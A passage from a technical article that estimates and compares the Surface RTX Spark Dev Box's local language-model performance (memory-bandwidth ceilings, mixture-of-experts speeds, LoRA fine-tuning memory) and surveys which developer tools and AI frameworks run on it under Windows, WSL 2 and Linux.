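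The wait does not have to recur at every step. If an agent adds a few thousand tokens to a context that is already in the cache, the software has to process only the new ones. Microsoft's claim therefore makes more sense for an agent that keeps a project's files or a long work history in memory as it works than for someone who pastes in several long books and asks a question.

### How fast can it write?

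In decode, the chip can't write faster than it can read the data for each token:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

The estimates below use DGX Spark's 273 GB/s. Faster memory chips could raise them by about 10%.

A conventional, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. A dense 70B model at 4.5 bits takes 39.4 GB, so its ceiling is

273 ÷ 39.4 ≈ 6.9 tokens per second.

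At 8 bits, the model could write at most 3.9 tokens per second. People read about four words, or five or six tokens, per second, so the 4-bit version would only just keep up with a reader. A dense 120B model at 4.5 bits could write at most 4 tokens per second.

Real speeds come fairly close to these ceilings. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters*, Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 versions of open-weight models on GB10 machines made by ASUS. Dense models on one machine took 1.12 to 1.27 times as long per token as the bandwidth alone would require, which would put the 70B model between 5.4 and 6.2 tokens per second. They also ran Mistral Medium 3.5, a dense model with 128 billion parameters, with half of its layers on each of two machines. With one user, the machines had to take turns, so the model ran at 2.4 tokens per second, about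 the speed that one machine with enough memory would achieve. Such a model could fit on the Dev Box with a modest context, but most people would find it too slow for interactive use.

A mixture-of-experts model avoids most of this reading. Many of its layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts in each of these layers and uses 4 per token, so it uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. All 117 billion must still stay in memory because the next token may need different experts.

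OpenAI's figures allow a fairly exact estimate of the data that gpt-oss-120b reads for each token:

| Part of the model | Parameters used | Precision | Data read |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Selected experts | 3.6 billion | 4.25 bits | 1.9 GB |
| Attention layers | 1.0 billion | 16 bits | 1.9 GB |
| Output layer | 0.6 billion | 16 bits | 1.2 GB |
| Total | 5.1 billion | | 5.0 GB |

The ceiling for gpt-oss-120b is 273 ÷ 5.0, or about 55 tokens per second. This is eight times the ceiling for the dense 70B model, even though it has two-thirds more parameters. Bhimani and colleagues measured 28 milliseconds per token, or 36 tokens per second. Gpt-oss-120b runs further below its ceiling than the dense models do, probably because fixed-time work, such as choosing experts and starting each calculation, takes up a larger share of a shorter step.

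The design suits this hardware unusually well, since a mixture-of-experts model needs a lot of memory but comparatively little bandwidth.

Nemotron 3 Super uses 12.1 billion parameters per token, more than twice as many as gpt-oss-120b, and its ceiling is between 16 and 40 tokens per second. If all 12.1 billion were stored at 4.5 bits, the model would read 6.8 GB per token and the ceiling would be 40. But Nvidia keeps some layers at 8 or 16 bits. The dimensions in Nvidia's paper imply that the selected experts contain about 4.8 billion of these parameters. If those were at 4.5 bits and all the others at 16, the model would read about 17 GB per token and the ceiling would be 16.

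A long context slows generation further because the attention layers read the cache for every new token. With a million tokens in Nemotron's cache, the model would have to read another 4.1 GB per token, which would lower its maximum speed to between 13 and 25 tokens per second. With a full context of 131,072 tokens, gpt-oss-120b would read 4.8 GB of cache per token and slow down by about half.

These speeds are still well above reading speed, so "interactive" fairly describes the writing phase. The word fits less well when the model reasons at length before answering, as Nemotron 3 Super does by default. At 20 tokens per second, 5,000 tokens of reasoning take over four minutes. An agent that goes through dozens of such rounds could work on a task for hours.

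### Getting more than one token from each reading

The ceiling assumes that the chip reads the parameters once for each token. Software can avoid this by batching requests, so that one read serves several of them. If eight people use the dense 70B model at once, the chip reads the 39.4 GB of parameters once and produces one token for each person. The total rises to about 55 tokens per second, while each person still gets almost 7. Adding requests keeps raising the total until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, at around 130 requests by the earlier estimate, or until the requests' separate caches fill the memory. A single developer can also benefit, since an agent may start several sub-agents that work in parallel.

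Batching helps mixture-of-experts models less because different requests need different experts. If each token in gpt-oss-120b chose its 4 experts at random, 16 requests would together need about 51 of the 128 in each layer. The chip would read 27 GB instead of 5, and the ceiling on total output would rise only about threefold, to 160 tokens per second. Bhimani and colleagues measured a peak of 186 tokens per second with 64 requests at once, or fewer than 3 for each request. (Their test included reading long prompts, which takes time away from writing.)

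Speed also depends on the software used to run the model. *SiliconBench* (2026) tested two popular programs, vLLM and llama.cpp, on a DGX Spark. With a very small model, going from one request to 16 at once multiplied vLLM's total output by 7.7, but llama.cpp's by only 2.

Speculative decoding speeds up even a single request. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it would read a short prompt. If each guess has probability q of being right and the draft contains d tokens, one pass yields on average

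1 + q + q² + … + q^d

tokens. With q = 0.8 and four guesses, that is 3.4. The gain in speed is smaller, because drafting takes time and a mixture-of-experts model may have to read more experts to check the extra tokens.

Emara and colleagues combined this method with several others on one DGX Spark. For a single request, they raised the speed of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a large mixture-of-experts model, from 27.9 to 119.6 tokens per second. Drafting nearly doubled the speed, 3-bit parameters added 43%, and making the tokens in a pass share experts added another 32%. Together, the changes lowered accuracy by up to 3.6 points on their tests. The ceilings above therefore apply to ordinary decoding, and good software can exceed them several times over with the same memory.

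### How large a model can it fine-tune?

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. With Adam, the usual training method, the computer typically stores 16 bytes for each parameter:

- 2 bytes for the parameter at 16 bits
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the direction in which to correct it
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy, so that small corrections do not vanish in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients

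At that rate, 112 GB is enough for 7 billion parameters, before counting the intermediate results that training also has to keep. A 120B model would need 1,920 GB. Some methods store the averages in fewer bits and could raise the limit, but full fine-tuning of a large model would still need too much memory.

LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, is a common way to freeze a model and train only a few added parameters. The software adds two thin matrices next to a large matrix of parameters. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters, while two thin matrices of 4,096 × 16 have 131,072 in total, or 0.8% as many. Only the added parameters need gradients and running averages, while the frozen ones take 2 bytes each. QLoRA also quantizes the frozen parameters to about 4 bits each.

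The next table assumes that the added parameters make up 1% of the model, which is a generous estimate, and that QLoRA stores each frozen parameter in 4.5 bits.

| Model size | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B | 128 GB | 17 GB | 6 GB |
| 30B | 480 GB | 65 GB | 22 GB |
| 70B | 1,120 GB | 151 GB | 51 GB |
| 120B | 1,920 GB | 259 GB | 87 GB |

Intermediate results take additional memory, which grows with the length and number of the training examples, though the software can save memory by discarding some results and computing them again later. The Dev Box should handle LoRA on models of up to perhaps 40 billion parameters, and QLoRA on a 70B model with plenty of room. QLoRA on a 120B model would leave only 25 GB for intermediate results, so it might work with short examples.

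Microsoft's claim about models that used to need rented hardware is therefore reasonable for LoRA and QLoRA. A 70B model with QLoRA needs more memory than any GeForce card has, but training it would be slow. Training with frozen parameters takes four to six operations per parameter per token, so at 55 teraflops a 70B model would train on 130 to 200 tokens per second. Training on 10 million tokens would take 14 to 21 hours, compared with about two hours for an 8B model.

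## How fast is the hardware in tests?

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the Dev Box. Gadget Hacks noted after the June announcement that there were no independent benchmarks, and Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) still listed the machine as "unmeasured" on 28 November. But reviewers have tested other computers with the same chip or a very similar one, and their results suggest the Dev Box would generate about 13 tokens per second with a dense 27B model and nearly 40 with gpt-oss-120b.

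The closest substitutes for the Dev Box are two small Windows desktops, ASUS's ProArt GR1X and MSI's EdgeMesa N AI+. Timm reports in *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ mit Nvidia RTX Spark im Test* that manufacturers may use only the full version of the chip in mini PCs, so both have the same processor and graphics cores as the Dev Box and differ from it mainly in power.

| Machine | Chip | Power for the chip | System |
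|---|---|---:|---|
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | RTX Spark | 100 W | Windows |
| ASUS and MSI mini PCs | RTX Spark | up to 140 W | Windows |
| RTX Spark laptops | RTX Spark | up to 80 W | Windows |
| DGX Spark and its Dell and ASUS versions | GB10 | about 140 W | Linux |

Notebookcheck reported on a leaked screenshot from a pre-release version of Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra, which showed power limits of 80 W for continuous work and 95 W for short bursts. If Microsoft kept those settings, the Dev Box has 20 W more than the laptop for long jobs, even though Sohail gave a target of 110 W for the laptop.

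### Writing speed

The most useful figures come from the review site StorageReview, which ran Qwen3.8 27B on four machines. Qwen3.8 27B is a dense open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. StorageReview ran it in Q4_K_M, a common format that stores most parameters in 4 to 5 bits. Voltgrid News collected the results, which all come from llama.cpp and are in tokens per second.

| Machine | System | One request | Eight requests, total |
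|---|---|---:|---:|
| Corsair FlexPrime V20C, Intel graphics card | Ubuntu | 19.8 | 35.4 |
| ASUS ProArt GR1X, RTX Spark | Windows | 13.1 | 40.0 |
| MSI EdgeMesa N AI+, RTX Spark | Windows | 13.0 | 39.8 |
| Dell Pro Precision, GB10, 64 GB | DGX OS | 11.0 | 35.3 |

The model takes up 18 GB in this format, according to Ivanov (2026), in *Does the code compile?* At DGX Spark's bandwidth of 273 GB/s, the ceiling for one request is therefore

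273 ÷ 18 ≈ 15 tokens per second.

The two RTX Spark machines reached about 86% of that, or about 78% if they have the faster 301 GB/s memory. Memory never quite delivers its rated bandwidth, and the chip also has to read the KV cache and do some work between tokens. Bhimani and colleagues found a similar gap for dense models on GB10 machines.

The Dev Box should also generate close to 13 tokens per second, since memory bandwidth limits this kind of work. That is about twice reading speed, but a 3,000-token reply would take nearly four minutes.

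The table does not show that Windows is faster than Linux, because the machines may have been tested with prompts and outputs of different lengths. StorageReview gave the Dell machine prompts of 8,192 tokens and had it write 1,024, but did not state either length for the two Windows machines. Reading an 8,192-token prompt takes about 8 seconds at the arithmetic speed that Panigrahy and colleagues measured on a GB10. If StorageReview counted that time, a machine that writes 13.1 tokens per second would score 11.9. Faster memory in the Windows machines could account for the rest of the gap.

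Corsair's machine is fastest for one user because its Intel card has 608 GB/s of memory bandwidth, more than twice as much as a GB10. That bandwidth allows at most about 34 tokens per second, but the machine reached only 59% of that. Llama.cpp may make poorer use of Intel hardware. The card's advantage also depends on the model fitting in the card's own memory. An 18 GB model fits, but gpt-oss-120b would not. A Mac Studio avoids that problem. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* gives the Mac Studio's memory bandwidth as 546 GB/s, twice that of DGX Spark, and predicts that it will generate text faster.

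Extra memory does not speed up a model that already fits. Voltgrid News reports that StorageReview found the 64 GB and 128 GB versions of Dell's GB10 machine ran models equally fast until the smaller one ran out of memory at 58.8 GB. Someone who only wants to run a 27B model would gain no speed from the Dev Box's 128 GB.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Ivanov tested larger models on an ASUS Ascent GX10, a GB10 machine with 128 GB of memory. Each model attempted six programming tasks five times each, in Rust, C++, Python, Go, TypeScript and React. Ivanov used compilers and hidden tests to check whether the code worked. Two models ran in llama.cpp and the others in Ollama, another program for running models locally.

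| Model | Size | Tokens per second | Median time per attempt | Attempts passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | about 30 GB | 95 | 22 s | 17 of 30 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 17 GB | 86 | 42 s | 15 of 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65 GB | 39 | 22 s | 26 of 30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18 GB | 31 | 54 s | 28 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 GB | 20 | 118 s | 25 of 30 |

The result for gpt-oss-120b is 71% of the ceiling of 55 tokens per second and close to the 36 that Bhimani and colleagues measured on the same chip. Because two separate tests agree, this is probably the most reliable prediction of the Dev Box's speed with a model of the size Microsoft advertises.

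Nemotron 3.5 Lightning ran further below the speed that memory bandwidth allows. It uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, or roughly 1.7 GB in this format, so bandwidth alone would allow 160 tokens per second. It reached 86, probably because fixed delays take up a larger share of such short steps.

By contrast, the dense Qwen3.8-27B's 31 tokens per second is twice the ceiling and more than twice what StorageReview measured. Reading 18 GB for every token at that speed would take 558 GB/s, more memory bandwidth than a GB10 has. Ollama probably used speculative decoding, which suits code because much of it is predictable. But this explanation is a guess, because Ivanov lists a built-in version of the method for the Qwen3.6 model and not for this one. The 31 tokens per second is not a reliable estimate of the Dev Box's speed in ordinary writing.

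Nemotron wrote more than twice as fast as gpt-oss-120b but took almost twice as long per attempt. Multiplying speed by time suggests that Nemotron typically wrote about 3,600 tokens per attempt and gpt-oss-120b about 860. Nemotron also failed half the time, and rerunning a failed task uses up any time a faster model saves.

The ranking at the top is less certain. Twenty-eight passes out of 30 is barely different from 26. After one run, gpt-oss-120b looked like the clear winner because it had passed all six tasks, but over five runs it passed only once on the Go task, the only one about running operations at the same time. DeepSeek V4 Flash is a large model that fits in memory only because its parameters take about 2 bits each. It did surprisingly well, but one attempt took 27 minutes.

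### Reading speed

Tests of reading speed are less complete. The clearest measurement is still the 3,800 tokens per second that Panigrahy and colleagues got from Mistral 7B. A dense model with four times as many parameters should read about a quarter as fast, so Qwen3.8 27B should read roughly 1,000 tokens per second. At that speed, it would need about 50 seconds to read 50,000 tokens of source files, or slightly more because of attention. Writing a 500-token answer would then take 38 seconds.

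Nvidia's chip has its largest advantage over AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 (Strix Halo) in reading speed. The AMD chip can also share up to 128 GB of memory between its processor and graphics. Tom's Hardware found that DGX Spark read prompts much faster because it has more computing power, and the wait for the first word differed most with long prompts. DGX Spark was generally faster at writing as well. The two came closest with Gemma 3 27B, a dense model from Google, which was slow on both. That makes sense because the AMD chip's memory is nearly as fast, at about 256 GB/s.

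For an agent, this advantage could matter more than writing speed, because agents often read long files and tool results and write only a short command in reply. A single figure for tokens per second therefore leaves out much of what a developer needs to know. HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review*, which covers AMD's own small desktop, uses a better method. It reports the wait for the first token and the writing speed separately, with prompts of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

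### Several requests at once

With eight requests at once, the RTX Spark mini PCs overtook Corsair's machine, because batching makes memory bandwidth matter less. But a total of 40 tokens per second is only 5 per request, slightly below reading speed. The total was about three times the speed with a single request, although a dense model could in theory get much closer to eight times.

Llama.cpp is probably part of the reason, since it also gained far less from batching than vLLM did in *SiliconBench*. StorageReview reported hundreds of tokens per second from a DGX Spark in batch work, such as generating training examples overnight. A Dev Box owner who wants to run many agents in parallel has reason to consider the software as carefully as the chip.

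### The processor, images and games

Reviewers of the October laptops largely agreed that RTX Spark's graphics processor is excellent and its main processor less impressive. Chiappetta (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*, rated its AI performance best in class and its multi-core speed strong, but listed low single-core scores as a weakness. Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* also praised its local AI performance. Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark* put Apple ahead on the main processor and Nvidia well ahead on graphics.

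*The Era of the AI Super-Desktop Has Arrived* (Ackerman, 2026) gives scores for the MSI mini PC, though one heading calls it a DGX Spark, apparently by mistake. In Geekbench 7, a set of everyday computing tasks, the MSI scored 2,620 with one core and 23,193 with all 20, or about nine times as much. Half of the cores are slower, and many tasks are hard to split evenly among cores.

The evidence for comparisons with rival processors is less direct. Notebookcheck reported that the leaked Surface Laptop Ultra result in the Cinebench 2026 rendering test was about level with the Ryzen AI Max+ 395 and Intel's Core Ultra X9 388H. Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite and Apple's M5 Max were noticeably faster in both the single-core and multi-core tests. Pre-release results can mislead, and Ferreira (2026), in *Mystery reviewer 'finds' Nvidia RTX Spark prototype laptop*, thought a July prototype of the same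 laptop was far from finished. But the comparison with AMD fits an earlier test of the GB10 in *Dell's version of the DGX Spark fixes pain points*, where Geerling found Dell's machine about level with a Ryzen AI Max+ 395 desktop in Geekbench 6, and slower than Apple's M3 Ultra.

Geerling also measured 675 gigaflops in Linpack, a test that solves a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers. This is about 1/1,500 of the advertised petaflop, but the figures don't conflict because the petaflop applies to 4-bit numbers on the graphics processor. The chip is still likely to be slow for scientific work that needs 64-bit precision.

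In Ackerman's tests with Geekbench AI, which runs small models for tasks such as recognizing images, the MSI machine scored 1,680 with 32-bit numbers, 3,309 with 16-bit numbers and 6,428 with 8-bit numbers. Each halving of the bits nearly doubled the score, and the theoretical peaks follow the same pattern.

In *I tested NVIDIA’s RTX Spark in an ASUS mini PC*, Hunt and Bowden (2026) reported nearly 22% faster image generation, apparently compared with an RTX Spark laptop. Bithrey (2026), in *Asus's Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC impressed me with its local AI*, also found the ASUS machine's graphics faster than in any laptop version. Ackerman measured 66 frames per second in *Cyberpunk 2077* with medium ray tracing and Nvidia's upscaling, which is playable but unremarkable for the money.

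### Nvidia's fine-tuning figures are too high

The main published fine-tuning results are Nvidia's own, for DGX Spark. Nvidia reports a peak of 82,739 tokens per second for full fine-tuning of a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters, and 53,658 for LoRA fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B.

These figures are not physically possible if Nvidia counted tokens in the usual way. Training with LoRA takes at least four operations per parameter per token, so the 8B result would require

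4 × 8 billion × 53,658 ≈ 1,700 trillion operations per second.

That is 1.7 petaflops, well above the 1 petaflop that Nvidia advertises for sparse 4-bit numbers. It is also about 14 times the chip's limit of 125 teraflops for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Full fine-tuning takes about six operations per parameter, so its result implies nearly 1.6 petaflops. Nvidia may have miscounted the tokens or used the wrong units.

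At 55 teraflops, LoRA training of an 8B model would process roughly 1,100 to 1,700 tokens per second. At that rate, 50 million tokens would take 8 to 12 hours, compared with about 16 minutes by Nvidia's figure. The slower estimate is the better one for judging whether a job will finish overnight.

### What does the 100 W limit change?

According to Timm, Nvidia expects raising power from 80 W to 140 W to improve performance by up to 15%. Hunt and Bowden's 22% gain for image generation is somewhat higher, perhaps because a laptop cannot always sustain its full 80 W. Both figures are near the 20% that the rough cube rule gives. If speed rises smoothly between 80 W and 140 W, a 100 W machine should be 6 to 8% faster than an 80 W laptop and 8 to 11% slower than a 140 W mini PC.

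This applies to work limited by arithmetic speed, including reading prompts, generating images, fine-tuning and compiling code. Few people would notice a 10% difference. The speed at which a model writes text for one user should hardly change, provided the Dev Box's memory is as fast as that in the ASUS and MSI machines. The slowdown could be larger when the CPU and GPU are both busy, for example when an agent compiles a program while a model is running. Geerling estimated that the Arm CPU in Dell's GB10 machine could draw about 140 W by itself, more than the Dev Box allows for the whole chip.

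It is harder to predict whether the Dev Box can hold its speed for hours. The DGX Spark had some trouble with this. In October 2025 the programmer John Carmack reported that one appeared to draw no more than 100 W and delivered about half the expected performance. He also said another user had reported a machine restarting during a long run, and wondered whether Nvidia had lowered the DGX Spark's limits before launch.

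Heat may not be the reason the chip reaches only about half its expected speed. If the chip shares the GeForce cards' restriction on 16-bit training arithmetic, its limit for that work is about 62 teraflops even when it is cool. Panigrahy and colleagues' results imply 55 teraflops, just below that limit. If a DGX Spark needs only about 100 W to reach this speed, the Dev Box may be no slower than the DGX Spark at such work.

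Cooling results from other machines do not apply to the Dev Box. MSI's 1.3-litre mini PC has two fans, while Microsoft has not explained how it cools the Dev Box. Results from Linux machines also need some caution, because drivers and programs differ. In *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ review*, Kampman (2026) thought that running Windows on this chip involved trade-offs.

Once reviewers have a Dev Box, they could check Microsoft's promise of consistent performance by fine-tuning a model for an hour or two, or by feeding it one long prompt after another. Measuring how fast a model writes would not be enough, because memory limits that speed and the graphics processor could slow down considerably without affecting the result.

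## Which developer tools work on it?

Most everyday programming tools run on the Dev Box, and so do the popular programs for running a model locally. Support is weaker for software that fine-tunes models or serves them to many users. Developers mostly write such software for Linux, so on the Dev Box it will usually have to run in WSL 2, the Linux environment inside Windows. As of early December, there was no supported way to install Linux on the machine itself.

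### What Microsoft installs

The Dev Box comes with Windows 11 Pro set up for programming. Microsoft installs the code editor VS Code, the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and Git, which tracks changes to code. It also installs Python and Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. PowerShell 7 is the default shell, the program that runs typed commands. Developer Mode, a Windows setting that makes it easier to install and test unfinished apps, is on by default. So is Do Not Disturb, and Microsoft has removed the Widgets panel. WSL 2 comes with CUDA and access to the graphics processor already configured.

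Microsoft's product page also lists two newer tools. Coreutils for Windows provides Linux-style commands for tasks such as copying and listing files. Intelligent Terminal, which was still experimental in June, shows failed commands to an AI agent that suggests fixes.

Little of this is exclusive to the Dev Box. Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) also announced Windows Developer Configurations, which set up much the same environment on any Windows 11 PC with one command. The standard configuration file installs WSL, PowerShell 7, Git, VS Code and Python, and makes File Explorer show hidden files and file extensions. The preinstalled setup probably saves an experienced developer an hour or two, so it isn't much of a reason to buy the machine.

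### Three routes to the graphics processor

**Windows ML** is Microsoft's system for running models inside Windows apps. The app supplies a model, normally in ONNX, a standard file format for a model's layers and parameters. Windows ML runs the model through an execution provider, a plug-in for a particular type of chip. On the Dev Box, the provider is Nvidia's TensorRT-RTX, which compiles the model for the graphics processor. It can, for example, merge several small operations into one, so the chip does not have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back.

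The same app can use a different provider on a PC with an AMD, Intel or Qualcomm chip, which suits companies that sell Windows software. It is less convenient for people who want to try a new model as soon as it comes out. Researchers usually publish new models for PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building and training them, so someone has to convert each model first.

Windows ML can also use a neural processing unit, but the Dev Box probably doesn't have one. Rudra (2026), in *Ubuntu Has an Image for RTX Spark Laptops*, reports that the laptop versions of RTX Spark include one and the desktop version does not. Without one, Windows features that require it would not work. This should matter little to AI developers, whose programs would use the much faster graphics processor anyway.

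**Native CUDA programs** don't use Windows ML. A program such as llama.cpp calls Nvidia's CUDA libraries, which send the work to the graphics processor through Nvidia's Windows driver. This gives the developer the most control, but the program, the libraries and the driver all need versions for Windows on Arm.

Those versions are very new. *NVIDIA RTX Spark Gets First Developer Drivers* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported the driver's first preview in July, three months before the first RTX Spark laptops went on sale. NVIDIA's *Port Your Windows Application to RTX Spark* now offers version 13.4 of the CUDA toolkit, which can build Arm programs on either an Arm or an x86 PC.

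Nvidia's *RTX Spark Developer Preview* had some serious known issues, including slow copying from ordinary memory to the graphics processor. Windows can move the contents of ordinary memory to disk, so CUDA usually copies the data through memory that Windows must leave in place. Nvidia advised programmers to put their data in that kind of memory from the start. It also warned that some automated PyTorch build jobs could freeze or restart the computer. Nvidia may have fixed both problems since.

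**WSL 2** runs a real Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in a lightweight virtual machine. Linux programs inside it can call CUDA without changes. The CUDA library passes each request out of the virtual machine to the Windows driver, which sends it to the graphics processor, so the user doesn't install a separate Linux graphics driver.

The Linux programs still have to be Arm versions. Developers often distribute AI software in containers, which package a program with everything it needs, and many containers exist only for x86. Windows' emulator does not translate Linux programs, so x86 containers need a separate, slow emulator. Software for DGX Spark is a safer choice because that machine also combines Arm Linux with an Nvidia graphics processor.

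By default, WSL 2's virtual machine can use only half of the PC's memory. The user can raise the limit in a settings file and should probably do so before loading a large model. It is unclear how the limit affects graphics memory on a machine where the CPU and GPU share one pool. Keeping model files on WSL 2's virtual disk also helps, since Linux programs read files stored on the Windows file system more slowly.

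### What did Microsoft change in Windows?

Microsoft raised the limit on how much memory the graphics processor may use, but its announcement does not give the new limit. The best figures come from owners and reviewers of a laptop, the ASUS ProArt P16 with 128 GB of memory. Pfeiffer (2026), in *putting linux on my rtx spark laptop*, cites a test by the French site Frandroid in which CUDA could use 109.7 GiB (about 118 GB) under Windows. That is slightly more than the 112 GB Mujtaba reported for the Dev Box.

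According to Pfeiffer, Windows on RTX Spark divides memory into three regions: one for the GPU, one for the CPU and one that both share dynamically. Microsoft's description of the Dev Box's 128 GB as "shared dynamically across CPU and GPU" therefore fits only the third region. Users can resize the GPU region in Nvidia's app, but have to restart the computer afterwards.

Frandroid reserved 91 GiB for the graphics processor, which leaves at most 37 GiB for Windows and ordinary programs, even when no model is running. A developer who switches from running a large model to compiling a large program might have to restart to change the reservation. A smaller reservation is more flexible, since CUDA can also use shared memory, within limits that Windows sets. TechSpot's *Windows could soon let you control how your PC splits memory* reported signs in August that Microsoft was preparing a similar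 control for Windows itself.

Microsoft also made larger memory pages available. An operating system hands out memory in units called pages and records where each page is in physical memory. Pages are often 4 KB, so a 65 GB model such as gpt-oss-120b would need about 16 million of them. With 2 MB pages, a common larger size, it would need about 31,000. The chip can cache only a limited number of these records, so it spends less time looking up addresses when there are fewer pages. Microsoft gives no measurement of the gain.

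The third change is to the scheduler, which decides which core each program runs on. A poor scheduler could leave an urgent task on one of RTX Spark's slower cores while a background job occupies a fast one. Microsoft adapted a method it calls workload profile scheduling to spread work across all 20 cores.

A comparison by Pfeiffer suggests it works reasonably well. Pfeiffer ran the file-compression program 7-Zip on the ASUS laptop under Linux and compared the scores with those StorageReview published for an HP laptop with the same chip running Windows.

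| 7-Zip test | Linux, ASUS | Windows, HP | Linux compared with Windows |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Compression, 1 thread | 7.22 | 7.31 | −1.2% |
| Decompression, 1 thread | 10.78 | 10.87 | −0.8% |
| Compression, 20 threads | 165.8 | 157.9 | +5.0% |
| Decompression, 20 threads | 148.5 | 144.5 | +2.7% |

The scores are in billions of instructions per second. The tests used different laptops and possibly different versions of 7-Zip, so gaps this small may have nothing to do with Windows. Windows does not seem to slow the processor much, at least for this kind of work.

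### Running x86 programs with Prism

Prism, the emulator in Windows on Arm, saves its translations of x86 instructions for reuse, so a program may run slowly at first and speed up once Prism has translated the parts it uses most. In 2025, Microsoft added support for AVX and AVX2, instructions that process several numbers at once and that many scientific and creative programs require. It later tuned Prism for RTX Spark.

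Emulated programs are slower because one x86 instruction can turn into several Arm instructions, and Prism does extra work to preserve x86's stricter rules about the order in which one core's changes to memory become visible to the others. Microsoft gives no typical figure for the slowdown on RTX Spark. The slowdown probably won't matter in a chat program or a small utility, but it would in a compiler that runs all day.

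For AI developers, incompatible software components are often a bigger problem than speed. An x86 program generally can't load an ordinary Arm library, or the reverse. Python developers can easily run into this problem because many Python packages contain compiled code. If a developer installs the x86 version of Python by mistake, it will run under Prism, but it can't load the Arm version of PyTorch. PyTorch's *Building Torch-TensorRT-RTX for Windows ARM64* therefore has users check that Python identifies the machine as ARM64 before they install anything else.

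Arm64EC lets software companies rebuild the slowest parts of a program for Arm while keeping x86 plug-ins they can't replace. NVIDIA recommends starting with emulation and converting only what needs it, since a full Arm version takes the most work.

Compatibility with ordinary Windows programs is now good. Thurrott's *Microsoft Touts Windows on Arm Ahead of Nvidia RTX Spark* reported over 7,000 verified apps and games in August and argued that buyers' doubts were long out of date. That argument is fair for office and creative software but weaker for AI tools, which depend on many specialised libraries, any of which may lack a Windows on Arm version.

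### Which AI tools run?

The first column of the table covers versions that use the graphics processor under Windows. The second is partly inferred from NVIDIA's published instructions for running vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Unsloth and ComfyUI on DGX Spark. Those tools should also run in WSL 2 on the Dev Box.

| Tool | Directly in Windows | In WSL 2 |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp and Ollama, for running models | Yes | Yes |
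| PyTorch, for building and training models | Pre-release version | Yes |
| ComfyUI, for generating images | Probably, with pre-release PyTorch | Should work |
| Unsloth, for fine-tuning | Planned in May, not confirmed since | Should work |
| vLLM and SGLang, for serving models | No official version found | Should work |

Llama.cpp is the safest choice. NVIDIA lists Arm versions of llama.cpp and Ollama, and StorageReview used llama.cpp for its speed tests under Windows. A developer who only wants to run a model and send it requests from another program may not need Linux.

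PyTorch is the most important of these tools because ComfyUI, Unsloth and vLLM all depend on it. An Arm version for Windows has existed since version 2.7, according to Microsoft's *PyTorch Arm native builds now available for Windows* (2025), but no Windows PC then combined an Arm processor with a current Nvidia graphics processor. For RTX Spark, developers have to go to Nvidia's server for nightly builds, which are released automatically with little testing. According to PyTorch, the available package works only with Python 3.13. To speed up PyTorch models with TensorRT on Windows, developers also have to compile the connecting software, Torch-TensorRT, from source.

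Microsoft wrote in May that ComfyUI already ran on all modern PC chips. The software it planned to bring to RTX Spark included PyTorch with CUDA, Unsloth and the Hugging Face libraries, which many developers use to download and train models. PyTorch with CUDA has arrived only in pre-release form. It is usable for experiments, but a project that needs an older Python version, or an extra package with its own CUDA code, can easily fail to install.

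The lack of vLLM is the most serious gap for someone who wants to run many agents at once. In *SiliconBench*, vLLM had a large lead in batching, so the choice of program can matter more than any of Microsoft's changes to Windows. In June, a user wrote in *DGX Spark*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, that vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's own TensorRT-LLM had no Windows support and that trying to develop such software on Windows had been "pure pain". Nvidia's list of tools for Windows on Arm includes none of the three.

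In October, Pfeiffer showed that vLLM works on the chip by running a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on the ASUS laptop, using Linux rather than WSL 2. The model took 68.2 GiB of memory and the KV cache another 21.1 GiB. Loading and compiling took about 16 minutes, which is tolerable for a server that stays on for days but annoying for a developer who switches models often.

No comparable test of vLLM in WSL 2 on an RTX Spark machine seems to exist yet. The virtual machine should slow vLLM only slightly when each request gives the graphics processor a lot of work, and somewhat more with small models, which send it many short tasks. The memory limits are the greater risk, because a model that only just fits under Linux might not fit when Windows and the virtual machine are also using memory.

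### Can it run Linux without Windows?

A reader commenting below Freedman's June article predicted that buyers would start by erasing Windows and installing "plain ol' Linux". DGX Spark already comes with DGX OS, Nvidia's version of the Linux system Ubuntu. Canonical's *NVIDIA DGX Spark* argues that this is useful because large cloud clusters can run the same software, so a developer can test a program on the desk and then move it to a data centre with few changes. The argument is a good one, though Canonical has an interest in making it as the company behind Ubuntu.

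As of early December, the Dev Box does not officially support Linux. Nvidia has just announced experimental support for two Linux systems on RTX Spark, Ubuntu and Omarchy. Endicott (2026), in *You can now run Linux on NVIDIA RTX Spark laptops*, included mini PCs in the headline. But Canonical's list of compatible machines, which Rudra reproduces, contains eight laptops from ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo and MSI. It includes no desktops and no Microsoft computers, not even the Surface Laptop Ultra. Omarchy supports only ASUS and Dell machines so far.

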